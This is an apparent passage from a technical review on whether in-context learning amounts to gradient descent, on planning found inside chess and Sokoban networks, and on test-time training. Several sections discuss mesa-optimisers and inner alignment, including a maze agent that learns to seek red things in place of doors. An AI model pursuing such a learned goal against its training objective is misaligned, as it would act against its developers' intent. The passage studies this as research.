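They compared the weights of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, with the weights that von Oswald and colleagues had constructed. At that size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the construction's key and query matrices would be zero. LLaMA-7B's matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This rules out the literal construction but not the algorithm, because a network could do the same calculation with few zeros if it stored its activations in different coordinates.

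Shen and colleagues' main argument is that the order of the examples affects in-context learning but not standard gradient descent, which adds up the slopes for all the examples before it changes the weights. They prompted LLaMA-7B with eight labelled news articles in ten different orders. Reordering the articles changed the model's next-word probabilities much more than it did when the model was fine-tuned on them.

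Deutch and colleagues replied that this objection is easy to avoid, because gradient descent can also take the examples one at a time, as it did in Dai and colleagues' fine-tuning. The two pairs from the previous section, (1, 0) → 2 and (1, 1) → 3, show that their order can then change the prediction. With a step size of 0.4 and coefficients that start at zero, a single step on both pairs together gives a prediction of 1.2 for the input (0, 1). Taking the pairs one at a time in the order given changes the coefficients to (0.8, 0) and then (1.68, 0.88), so the prediction is 0.88. In the opposite order, the coefficients become (1.2, 1.2) and then (1.52, 1.2), so the prediction is 1.2.

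Shen and colleagues tested two methods that depend on order, SGD and Adam, and found both less sensitive to it than prompting. But they trained for up to 200 passes over the examples, and sensitivity fell during training. Dai and colleagues made only one pass, which could leave order with a much larger effect. Prompting's sensitivity to order is therefore evidence against standard gradient descent, but less clear evidence against gradient descent that processes one example at a time.

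Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most likely next tokens from prompted and fine-tuned LLaMA-7B. They fine-tuned either the whole model or one layer's value matrix. In both cases, the fine-tuned model's list overlapped less with the prompted model's list than the lists from two orderings of the same prompt overlapped with each other. Fine-tuned models with different learning rates and training times also mostly disagreed with one another. Since two runs that both use gradient descent can differ in this way, the mismatch isn't clear evidence that prompting works by a different process.

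The difference in how many examples each method needs is harder to reconcile with the equivalence. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy on the news task and 49% on SST2. With 512 examples it reached 69% and 75%, which Shen and colleagues describe as comparable to prompting with far fewer examples. They suggest that the prompted model may rely on task location, but conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis. They couldn't test every part of the network that might contain a small model of its own. None of the three studies used a language model with more than 7 billion weights.

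### A prompt rewritten as a change of weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) also describes the effect of a prompt as a weight change, but its result is exact and holds with the softmax included. The result concerns a transformer block, which consists of an attention layer and a small feedforward network. The network first multiplies the attention output by a matrix W.

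Let a be the attention output at the current token when the model sees that token alone, and a′ the output when it also sees the context. With the context, the multiplication gives Wa′. To get the same result without the context, we need a change ΔW such that

(W + ΔW)a = Wa′

Subtracting Wa from both sides leaves ΔW·a = W(a′ − a). Many matrices satisfy this. The one with the smallest sum of squared entries is

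ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here aᵀ is a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is the dot product of a with itself. If we multiply ΔW by a, aᵀa cancels the denominator and leaves W(a′ − a), as required. ΔW is a single outer product, so it has rank one, which means its output is a multiple of the same fixed list of numbers for every input.

For example, let W be the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, and let the attention output be (1, 0) without context and (1, 1) with it. The difference is (0, 1) and ‖a‖² is 1, so ΔW is the outer product of (0, 1) and (1, 0), the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). W + ΔW then has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). It maps (1, 0), the attention output without context, to (1, 1), which is what W gives with the context. Everything after this step receives the same numbers and produces the same output.

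Real transformers also have skip connections, which carry the attention output past the feedforward network. Dherin and colleagues show that these need a second correction, which adds a′ − a to the block's output bias. In a ten-layer transformer, the original and rewritten calculations agreed to about one part in a million.

The derivation assumes only that the context changes a to a′ and that a is not zero. The context could be worked examples, a shopping list or random characters. Dherin and colleagues say that the result holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights a model has before training.

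For a one-number version, suppose a shop till multiplies every price by 1.2 to add tax, and a coupon lowers a price from 10 to 8. The customer pays 9.60. We could get the same total by saying that the price is still 10 and the coupon has changed the multiplier to 0.96, but the till hasn't learned anything and its multiplier is still 1.2. If the same coupon lowers a price of 20 to 18, the customer pays 21.60 and the imagined multiplier becomes 1.08.

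The change in a transformer block likewise depends on the token it is processing, whereas fine-tuning makes one change that applies to every later input. In the matrix example, another token might have an attention output of (0, 1) without context. The new matrix leaves (0, 1) unchanged, so if the context also affects this token, we need a different ΔW.

### What the identity leaves open

Dherin and colleagues also describe reading a prompt as gradient descent. As the context grows one token at a time, the formula gives a sequence of matrices, and they show that each step is a gradient step on some loss. They explain that this means little in itself, because for any sequence of changes, even a random one, one can choose losses whose gradients produce it. For example, if a weight goes from 2 to 5 and then to 1, the first move is a gradient step on the loss −3w and the second is a gradient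 step on the loss 4w, both with a learning rate of 1.

The description would be more informative if every step reduced the same meaningful error. Dherin and colleagues prove that this happens for linear attention with specially chosen weights, where the full prompt amounts to one gradient step on the squared error. The result again shows only that suitable weights exist. They also trained transformers on linear regression and compared the implied weight changes with those from fine-tuning on the same examples. Both sets of changes reduced the error in much the same way and pointed in similar directions. This is evidence that the implied changes are useful for the task, but these models were trained to solve regression problems from examples, and the experiments don't include a language model.

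Another experiment replaced attention with a recurrent layer. The implied changes became smaller as the prompt grew when the model used attention, but stayed erratic when it used the recurrent layer. Dherin and colleagues think this explains why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning. However, softmax attention computes a weighted average, and adding one item to many usually changes their average only slightly. Some of the decline might therefore also appear in an untrained model, which is worth checking.

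They also tried to replace a prompt with a single weight change for all queries, which they fitted to the separate changes for up to 100 queries. In a single-layer regression model, fitting to more queries made the fixed change work better on new ones. This could lead to a way of compressing prompts. Installing such a change would actually alter a model's weights, but the model would not have made that change by reading the prompt.

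The paper is inconsistent about what the identity explains. It defines the weight updates as "implicit" because the hardware never carries them out, but it also calls rank-one updates the mechanism by which transformers implement in-context learning. The first description is right, because a mechanism consists of steps the network actually performs, and here the network applies attention and then multiplies the result by an unchanged matrix. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theory, again with a rank-one change, and leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

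Researchers can test a proposed mechanism by altering the quantities it involves. Dherin and colleagues cite experiments on function vectors, in which researchers extracted a compact representation of a task from a language model's activations and inserted it into a new context, causing the model to perform the task. These experiments show that the model uses the representation, but not whether the model computed it by gradient descent, by recognising a familiar task, or in some other way.

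### Three statements about a model and its prompt

Much of the confusion comes from treating three claims as one: that the weights change, that the computation can be rewritten as a weight change, and that the model runs a learning algorithm. These cases show that each claim can be true or false independently of the others.

| Case | Do the weights change? | Can we rewrite the prompt's effect as a weight change? | Does a learning algorithm run? |
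|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained transformer reading a prompt | No | Yes | No |
| Linear attention layer trained on regression | No | Yes | Yes, a gradient step that outer training produced |
| Pretrained language model reading examples | No | Yes | Possibly, but nobody has shown that it is gradient descent |
| Picture classifier with the rotation exercise | Yes | There is no prompt to rewrite | Yes, one that its designers wrote |

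We can check the first statement by comparing the stored weights before and after the model reads the input. Test-time training changes them. In *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions*, Kuwataka and Suzuki (2025) compare test-time training with in-context learning and rightly count Dherin and colleagues' result as in-context learning.

The second statement needs no experiment, since the formula guarantees it for any block whose attention output isn't zero. The third needs evidence like that from the weights and mistakes of the single regression layer, and the studies of language models contain no comparable result. Those models may still run some learning algorithm on their prompts, and GPT-5's success with altered arithmetic suggests that some of them do, but that algorithm doesn't have to be gradient descent.

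## Networks that plan with fixed weights

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through candidates and scores them by an objective it represents explicitly. The bandit agents and regression transformers adapt to their input, but nobody has shown that they meet both conditions. Some game-playing networks come closer because they represent their own future moves and use them to choose the next one, although their input contains no examples to learn from.

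### Probes and interventions

Researchers study these networks with probes, as in the regression experiments. A linear probe has a list of numbers for each possible answer. The dot product of each list with the activations is that answer's score, and the probe predicts the answer with the highest score. Suppose a probe uses two activations to predict whether an agent will push a box up from a certain square or never push one from there. If its lists are (2, 0) for "up" and (0, 2) for "never", activations of (1, 0) give scores of 2 and 0, so the probe predicts "up".

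An accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe decodes. The probe may have learned to compute the answer itself, so researchers compare it with probes trained on the activations of an untrained network or on the raw input.

In an activation intervention, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the output. If they add (0, 2) to the activations in the example, the scores become 2 and 4 and the probe's prediction changes to "never". This doesn't show that the network uses these activations, because the researchers added exactly what the probe detects. But if the agent also stops pushing the box up, the network must be using something in them. An intervention is therefore stronger evidence than a probe, but it also needs a control, because any large enough change can disrupt a network.

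### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine at the time. Leela normally combines a network with a hand-written program that searches through possible moves. The researchers studied only the network, a 15-layer transformer that can choose a move in a single forward pass. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so they could examine the activations at each square separately.

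The researchers collected about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker network didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, the activations at h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

To test this, they used activation patching. They made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then they ran Leela on the original board, but replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the changed board. In layer 10, doing this at the square where the third move ends lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the changed square and the one where the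 first move ends, averaged 0.55.

One attention head often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting a single attention weight in this head to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Other heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers blocked the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the third move's square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases, as expected if Leela uses these heads to work out what the piece could do from there. A probe identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

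Jenner and colleagues selected difficult puzzles, so their results don't show that Leela looks ahead in every position. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle. They distinguish this look-ahead from search, which would compare several lines, and say they didn't test for search.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found weaker signs of look-ahead up to the seventh move. Cruz also studied puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves, where patching the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. Cruz concludes that Leela considers several lines. But the probabilities of all moves add up to 1, so anything that weakens one line favours the other. The result shows that both lines influence the choice, but not that Leela scores them by a common standard. Cruz grants that the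 experiments can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### Winning moves that Leela finds and discards

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's output stage to earlier layers to see which move each layer would produce. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer produced the winning move but the final output was a different move. Patching, ablation and probes gave much the same evidence of look-ahead in these puzzles as in puzzles that Leela solved, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. Late layers increasingly favoured safe moves over aggressive ones. When the researchers changed the activations to counteract this preference, Leela solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles.

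These failures are relevant to the second condition because they show that Leela's choice of move doesn't always follow its own best evaluation. Leela has another output, which estimates the chance of winning from a given position. In 97.0% of the failed puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move Leela chose. Leela would need separate forward passes to get the two estimates, so it can't compare them when it chooses a move in one pass.

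Leela is trained to predict how often the search program would explore each move. Sandmann and colleagues show that in these puzzles the program would explore the winning move almost exclusively, so the training objective isn't the cause of the failure.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid until each is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that learned the game by reinforcement learning. Its designers gave it no separate model of how moves change the board, but it runs its recurrent layers three times before each move. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does.

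For the first condition, they trained linear probes to predict which way, if at all, the agent would next push a box off each square. Probes trained on the network's activations did far better than probes trained on the board. The predicted directions usually formed routes from boxes to targets.

When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps at the start of a level, its plans improved although the board stayed the same. The improvement came from extra computation, not new information, so this isn't in-context learning. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that such an agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it the same kind of extra time. Its internal plan predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead.

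To test whether the plans influence behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long route, either for the agent or for a box. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's list for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its list for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often, in percent, the agent then solved the level by the long route, compared with interventions that used random probes.

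| Layer | Agent's route | Random probes | Box's route | Random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The agent clearly uses these activations to choose its route. The evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker and consists mainly of examples in which the agent seems to start on a route, find it blocked, and switch to another.

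### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the weights of a network with the same architecture. They found groups of activations, which they call path channels, that each stand for one direction. A high value at a square means that a box there, or the agent itself, will move in that direction. The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

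1. Some weights respond to the picture of the board and activate path channels next to boxes and targets.
2. Other weights extend these beginnings square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative values. The same weights carry these back along a blocked path and erase it, so another path can take its place.
4. If two paths leave a square in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

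Several interventions support this description. In a level with two equally good routes, one normally suppressed the other, but both stayed active after the researchers removed the weights connecting the two directions. Clearing the stored values of all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards but solved a 40×40 level after the researchers multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4.

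They also found that earlier probes had partly relied on channels that were merely correlated with the plan. Attempts to change the agent's next action worked 20.7% of the time through a probe for the agent's movement, compared with 53.2% when made directly through the path channels.

### Answers to the four questions

In both games, only the network's activations change during play. Outer training produced the rules for how they change, though the Sokoban network's designers made planning easier by running its layers several times per move. Leela's look-ahead lasts for one forward pass, while the Sokoban network carries its plan from step to step until the level ends.

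The question about the objective is the hardest, and the two conditions have to be judged separately. The evidence that the Sokoban network meets the first condition is strong, because we can see it build alternative paths, discard blocked ones and choose between the rest. Researchers have shown that Leela looks ahead, but they still only infer that it compares different lines of play.

The second condition is an inference in both cases. Taufeeque and colleagues interpret the strength of a path's activation as its value, since targets raise it and obstacles lower it. But the training reward also deducts 0.1 for every step, and the activations don't measure path length. The network tends to take short routes because they usually connect a box and a target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

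They conclude that agentic mesa-optimisers exist, and that transformers doing regression don't qualify because regression isn't agentic behaviour. Their network is probably the best example so far. But they haven't shown that it explicitly represents an objective, if that requires a score the network could apply to any plan.

### The dispute over search

Hubinger and colleagues weren't sure that search was the right criterion. They assumed that search would lead to coherent objectives, but said it was unclear whether it was necessary or sufficient for this. The forum post *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* objects that their definition excludes humans, supposedly the standard example, because human optimisation is mostly implicit.

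Abram Demski argues in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* that the most useful definition of a mesa-optimizer doesn't require explicit search. He calls a system that plans or otherwise searches internally a mesa-searcher. A mesa-controller is any system that effectively steers towards an objective, whether it searches, works like a thermostat, or has memorised what to do. He argues that two equally effective systems are equally dangerous, whatever algorithms they use.

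Demski also doubts that search has a clear boundary. A program can try every possibility, use shortcuts to try fewer, or improve a guess step by step, as Newton's method does. It can also calculate the answer directly, follow a decision tree, or look it up in a table. These methods form a continuum, and he proposes to include all of them so that nobody has to decide where search ends.

Richard Ngo objected that this covers any highly competent policy. One commenter suggested using the term "competent policy" and noting that some of these policies search, some learn, and some do both or neither. Demski then excluded systems that are completely short-sighted, such as one that only answers the current question well, though he hadn't settled on a definition of short-sightedness. Adam Shimi preferred to ask whether a system is goal-directed.

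The choice of definition decides which networks count:

| Network | Searches for a represented objective | Mesa-controller, as revised | Behaves as if it had a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression transformer | No, unless a fixed gradient formula counts | No, it only predicts the next output | No |
| Bandit agent | Not shown | Yes, it tries arms now to earn more later | Arguably, within its game |
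| Chess network | Look-ahead shown, the rest inferred | Yes | Mostly, though it misses wins it has found |
| Sokoban network | Search shown, objective inferred | Yes | Yes |

All four are competent policies, at least on inputs like those in training, so the term doesn't distinguish between them. Demski is right that a harmful system would be just as harmful without an explicit search. But the narrower definition gives researchers something specific to look for inside a network. Demski himself thinks an explicitly represented objective might turn out to be the more practical criterion, because there is little reason to expect a system without one to pursue the same wrong goal in many different situations.

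### Why a learning algorithm need not have a goal

None of these definitions treats mesa-learning as proof of a goal, and mesa-learning may not even involve search. A commenter on Scholl's post, *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, gave the bandit agent's updating of its value estimates as an example of a probably benign inner search, but added that they wouldn't normally call it search.

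A goal can conflict with the training objective only if the system uses it to choose between outcomes. The regression transformer adjusts its prediction to fit the examples, and the experiments give no evidence that it chooses outputs for their effects on the world. It predicts badly on unusually large inputs because its method fails there, and we don't need a conflicting goal to explain this.

To illustrate a real conflict, Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent trained to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to go to doors or to go to red things. Suppose we train one agent of each kind, and both learn the layout of a new maze as they explore it, with their weights fixed. As long as the doors are red, both agents reach them equally fast and improve at the same rate, so we can't tell which goal either has by measuring how well it learns. In a maze with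 blue doors and red furniture, the agent that goes to red things would use the same learning ability to find the furniture.

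## Models trained on the test input before they answer

The networks described so far keep their weights fixed during use, but test-time training changes a model's weights before it answers. Researchers first did this by training on single images, and later by training on the examples in a language model's prompt.

### Practice on a picture without a label

In 2019, Sun and colleagues built an image classifier that is trained on a test image before classifying it. The program rotates the image and trains the model to predict the angle, so this training doesn't need a label for the object in the image. It changes the model's early layers, which are used to predict both the angle and the object.

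A small example, adapted from their paper, shows how this can help with the main task. Suppose the early layers consist of a single weight a = 1 and the input is 1. The main output multiplies the result by 1 and the practice output multiplies it by 2, giving 1 and 2. The program has the right practice answer, 4, but not the right main answer, 2. One gradient step on half the squared practice error, at a learning rate of 0.1, raises a by 0.1 × (4 − 2) × 2 = 0.4. The main output rises to 1.4, which is closer to 2. If the right main answer had been 0.5, the same step would have made the prediction worse.

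Sun and colleagues measured how closely the gradients of the two tasks agreed on 75 sets of corrupted images. Test-time training reduced the error more on sets where the gradients agreed more closely, with a correlation of 0.93.

The table shows the percentage of pictures that the network misclassified, for the original test pictures and for three severe corruptions.

| Network | Original | Noise | Fog | Pixelation |
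|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on objects only | 8.9 | 50.5 | 28.1 | 55.8 |
| Trained on objects and angles, then fixed | 8.1 | 49.4 | 27.5 | 51.6 |
| Updated on each picture, then reset | 7.9 | 45.6 | 25.1 | 47.2 |
| Updated on each picture, changes kept | 8.2 | 25.8 | 16.9 | 18.1 |

The network in the second row is the right baseline for judging the update because it had the same outer training as the two below it. With a reset after each picture, the update reduces the error on noisy pictures by about 4 points. When the program keeps the changes, the error falls by almost 24 points, because the early layers gradually adapt to the noise. On the larger ImageNet set, the update raised accuracy on noisy pictures from 2.1% to 3.1% with resets. Without resets, accuracy reached 26.3% and was still rising near the end of a stream of 50,000 pictures.

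Keeping the changes makes sense only if the next picture resembles the previous ones. In the main experiments, each stream contained a single kind of corruption. The method also helped when the noise gradually increased, but it might not help if the pictures changed abruptly from fog to bright sun.

The exercise also has to suit the picture. On a small set of video frames, the version that resets after each picture raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% and on ships from 66.7% to 77.8%, but accuracy on airplanes stayed at 70.2%. Many of the airplane pictures had black margins on two sides, which reveal the angle of rotation. In others the plane was surrounded by sky, and even a person often couldn't have told which way up it was.

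Test-time training is slow because each gradient step needs a forward and a backward pass for every copy of the image in the batch. Ten steps on batches of 32 copies would take about 640 times as much computation as a normal prediction.

### Exercises made from a puzzle's examples

If a prompt contains solved examples, a language model can be trained on them before it answers. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024), Akyürek, Damani and colleagues did this with puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must apply it to a new grid. The solver has two attempts to get every square right.

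They first fine-tuned Llama models on other puzzles of this kind. For each test puzzle, the program then does the following:

1. It makes leave-one-out exercises. If the puzzle has demonstrations A, B, C and D, one exercise shows B, C and D and asks for the second grid of A. Another shows A, C and D and asks for B. Changing the order of the demonstrations gives more exercises.
2. It rotates and flips the grids, swaps colours, or applies similar transformations to every grid in an exercise. It uses at most 250 exercises per puzzle.
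3. It trains a small adapter on the exercises and leaves the original weights alone. The method, LoRA, adds the product of two narrow matrices to a weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 128 has about 1 million numbers to train, compared with 17 million in the matrix itself.
4. It gives the adapted model the whole puzzle in several rotated and flipped versions, and turns the answers back. The most frequent answers within each version go forward to a second vote, which picks the two final attempts.
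5. It starts the next puzzle with a new adapter.

The transformations add training data and can also change the rule. If the rule is "move the shape down", turning the exercise upside down changes it to "move the shape up". An adapter that only stored "down" would fail on that exercise, so the model has to get the direction from the demonstrations.

### How much the training added

Akyürek and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time, using a model with 1 billion weights and 80 puzzles.

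| Version | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| No training on the demonstrations' own outputs | 26 |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| Single pairs in place of leave-one-out exercises | 18 |
| No transformations | 13 |
| Fine-tuned model without test-time training | 5 |

The rise from 5 to 29 puzzles is the roughly sixfold gain mentioned in the abstract. The paper gives some of these figures as percentages, but it also describes a drop of 11 puzzles as 38%, which fits only if the full method solved 29 of the 80 puzzles (36%).

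On the full public set of 400 puzzles, test-time training raised the score of a model with 8 billion weights from 18.3% to 47.1%. The same procedure reached 53.0% with a model of that size from BARC, another ARC system. BARC's designers had scored 39.3% using a form of test-time training. Adding BARC's program-writing model raised the score to 61.9% (62.8% in the paper's table of results), about the same as the average person's 60.2%. This combination scored 47.5% on a set of puzzles that isn't public. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that those puzzles may differ more from the training data. They also warn that the Llama models' pretraining data may have included the public puzzles.

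Other systems have scored higher. On the public puzzles, the paper's own comparison table gives 82.8% for o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

The ARC gains are hard to attribute to the update alone, because the full method also uses transformed puzzles and voting. The fine-tuned baseline's description suggests that it answered without them, and if so, part of the gain comes from them. Akyürek and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult language tasks, where they used no transformations, voting or preliminary fine-tuning. Accuracy was 40.9% with no examples, 50.5% with ten examples in the prompt, and 57.8% after test-time training on the same ten. Training on single pairs gave only 51.5%, so most of the gain depended on the leave-one-out format.

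Accuracy rose by at least 2 points on 12 of the 27 tasks and fell by at least 2 points on two. Accuracy at evaluating logical expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%, perhaps because that task needs a step-by-step calculation.

### The updated model still learns in context

After training the adapter, the program puts all the demonstrations back into the prompt before the model answers. The weights no longer change, so this stage is in-context learning by the usual definition, while the earlier stage is test-time training. The exercises have the same form as the final question, with demonstrations followed by a grid to complete, so the update trains the model to use demonstrations better for this puzzle.

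To find out what each stage contributes, researchers can run the same puzzles under several conditions.

| Condition | Demonstrations in final prompt | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | None |
| Prompt only | Yes | None |
| Update only | No | On this puzzle |
| Both | Yes | On this puzzle |
| Step size zero | Yes | Runs, but changes nothing |
| Another puzzle's data | Yes | On a different puzzle |

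A step size of zero stops the weights from changing but keeps the rest of the procedure, including the transformations and the vote. Training on another puzzle shows how much the model gains from general practice with the format. Suppose a model scores 20% with the prompt only, 28% with a step size of zero, 33% after training on another puzzle and 45% after training on the test puzzle. The rest of the procedure then accounts for 8 points, general practice for 5, and the test puzzle's own examples for 12.

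On ARC, the shared adapter did worse than separate adapters, which suggests that the update stores something specific to each puzzle. On BIG-Bench Hard it did better, apparently because training on one task helps with others. For example, training on puzzles about the order of five objects also helped with puzzles about three.

*Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) compares most of the main conditions. The table gives accuracy in percent on two of its benchmarks. The ARC results come from a model with 1 billion weights, first fine-tuned on 400 other puzzles.

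| Method | BIG-Bench Hard | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 40.9 | 1.0 |
| Examples in the prompt | 50.4 | 13.3 |
| Ordinary LoRA training | 51.7 | 13.5 |
| Leave-one-out training, examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 23.8 |
| Gradient steps on stored keys and values | 57.9 | 23.8 |
| Leave-one-out training, then steps on keys and values | 58.2 | 25.8 |

The third row measures the update alone if the LoRA-trained model answers without examples in its prompt. In that case, the prompt and the update each add about 12 points on ARC, and nearly 23 together. On BIG-Bench Hard, they add 9.5 and 10.8 points separately but only 16.9 together, so their benefits partly overlap. The comparison isn't exact, because the combined method also trains on different exercises.

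Lu and colleagues used no transformations or voting on ARC, so their rise from 13.3% to 23.8% is a cleaner estimate of how much a weight update adds to prompting alone. This gain is much smaller than sixfold, although the preliminary fine-tuning also differed.

Their own method, in the fifth row, leaves every weight unchanged. The model first reads the demonstrations and stores keys and values for them. The program then runs gradient descent on those keys and values, hiding the entries for whichever demonstration the model has to solve. Before any gradient steps, the method is ordinary in-context learning. At that stage, on one ARC puzzle, the model correctly used red to complete crosses but painted over black squares that should have stayed. After 200 steps, it solved the puzzle.

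Lu and colleagues present this as an alternative to test-time training because the model's weights stay fixed. But the program adjusts the keys and values as parameters to reduce a loss that the designers chose, so it is also test-time training by a broad definition. It matched the LoRA method in about half the training time, which suggests that useful changes can be made outside the weights.

### When an update helps an in-context learner

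The regression experiments provide a simple case in which one can calculate the benefit. Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners*, analysed a single layer of linear attention. For a new input x, it predicts

x·(Wu), with u = Σ yᵢxᵢ

where the sum runs over the n examples in the prompt and outer training has set the matrix W. If the functions in training had coefficients scattered evenly in all d directions, the best W multiplies u by 1/(n + d + 1). The layer then takes one gradient step on the prompt's examples, just as in the regression experiments.

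Test-time training adds a gradient step on W itself, using k more examples of the same function. There are now two gradient steps, one on implicit coefficients inside the forward pass and one on the layer's real weights. When there is no noise and n and d are large, the second step reduces the squared error by about

k/(k + d) × (d/(n + d))³

on a scale where always predicting 0 gives an error of 1. The first factor grows with the amount of training data. The second shrinks as the prompt gets longer, because the model then has less left to learn.

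Gozeten and colleagues also calculated what happens if W starts at zero, without pretraining. The table shows the results of their formulas for a prompt with as many examples as directions (n = d).

| Training examples | Error, pretrained start | Error, start from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| d/2 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| 4d/3 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 4d | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Pretraining helps when there are few examples but makes the results worse when there are many. After a single step from W = 0, Wu points in the direction determined by the k training examples, whatever the prompt contains. The prompt affects only the size of Wu, so the layer has in effect memorised the task. The pretrained matrix, which suits all functions equally well, makes errors that one such step can't remove.

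Whether starting from zero is better depends on how well pretraining fits the task. In this model, starting from zero is always better if the new function uses only directions that never varied in pretraining, and the pretrained start is always better if pretraining fits the function perfectly. A small transformer with the GPT-2 architecture also did better with pretraining when it had few examples and without it when it had many, but it too had trained only on linear functions. Since nobody would discard a language model's pretraining to solve one puzzle, the practical lesson is mainly that an update is most useful when the task differs from pretraining and there are many examples.

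Gozeten and colleagues also tested TabPFN, a transformer that classifies rows of a table by reading labelled rows in its prompt. After test-time training, it did almost as well with 200 rows in the prompt as it did with 1,000 rows without the training. Each later prediction therefore takes less compute, but the update itself used 1,000 labelled rows, so the need for labelled data doesn't fall fivefold.

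Kuwataka and Suzuki extend the theory to functions that apply a curve to a weighted sum of the inputs. Both the sum's coefficients and the curve change from task to task. Their procedure first uses the pretrained model's outputs as training targets, then uses true labels to find the coefficients, and finally retrains the last layer to fit the curve. They prove that with enough examples and a wide enough network, the error approaches the noise level.

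The final predictor in this proof doesn't take the demonstrations as input. Keeping them helps when data are scarce, but in this type of attention they cause an error that adding more demonstrations doesn't remove. The result therefore concerns an update that replaces in-context learning at the last step, whereas the ARC system combines the two.

In their theory, in-context learning alone can't adapt to a new curve. But when they trained a two-layer GPT-2 model, it did so well from the prompt alone that test-time training added almost nothing. Test-time training clearly helped only after they changed the range of curves at test time. This again suggests that the main reason to change the weights is to handle unfamiliar tasks.

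### Reinforcement learning on the test problem

When a difficult mathematics question comes without solved examples, *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, trains the model on its own answers. The model answers the question many times, and the program gives a reward of 1 to each attempt that gave the most common answer and 0 to the others. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

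Suppose six of a model's ten attempts give 12, four give 15, and the program rewards the most common answer. This makes the model more reliable if 12 is right. But if 15 is right, the program rewards a mistake, which becomes harder to correct as more attempts give 12 in the next round. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this failure and uses an external tool to check the answers, so that a wrong answer can be rejected even when it is the most common.

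*TTRL* nevertheless reports that the trained model can do better than the majority vote that supplied its rewards, and almost as well as a model trained on the same questions with the right answers. Most of the rewards can be correct even when the winning answer is wrong, which helps explain this result. For example, if three of ten attempts agree on a wrong answer and the other seven give seven different wrong answers, the program wrongly rewards the three but correctly gives no reward to the other seven.

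*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that majority voting discards useful information. A six-to-four vote produces the same label as a unanimous one, though it should inspire less confidence. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the field has lacked a formal account of when such labels are reliable. As with the rotated airplanes, training can reduce the loss without improving the answer.

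This risk is smaller when a program can score each attempt directly. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) introduces TTT-Discover, which trains a language model by reinforcement learning on one hard problem while the model tries to solve it. For example, when the problem is to write faster code for a computer chip, the reward is based on the code's measured running time.

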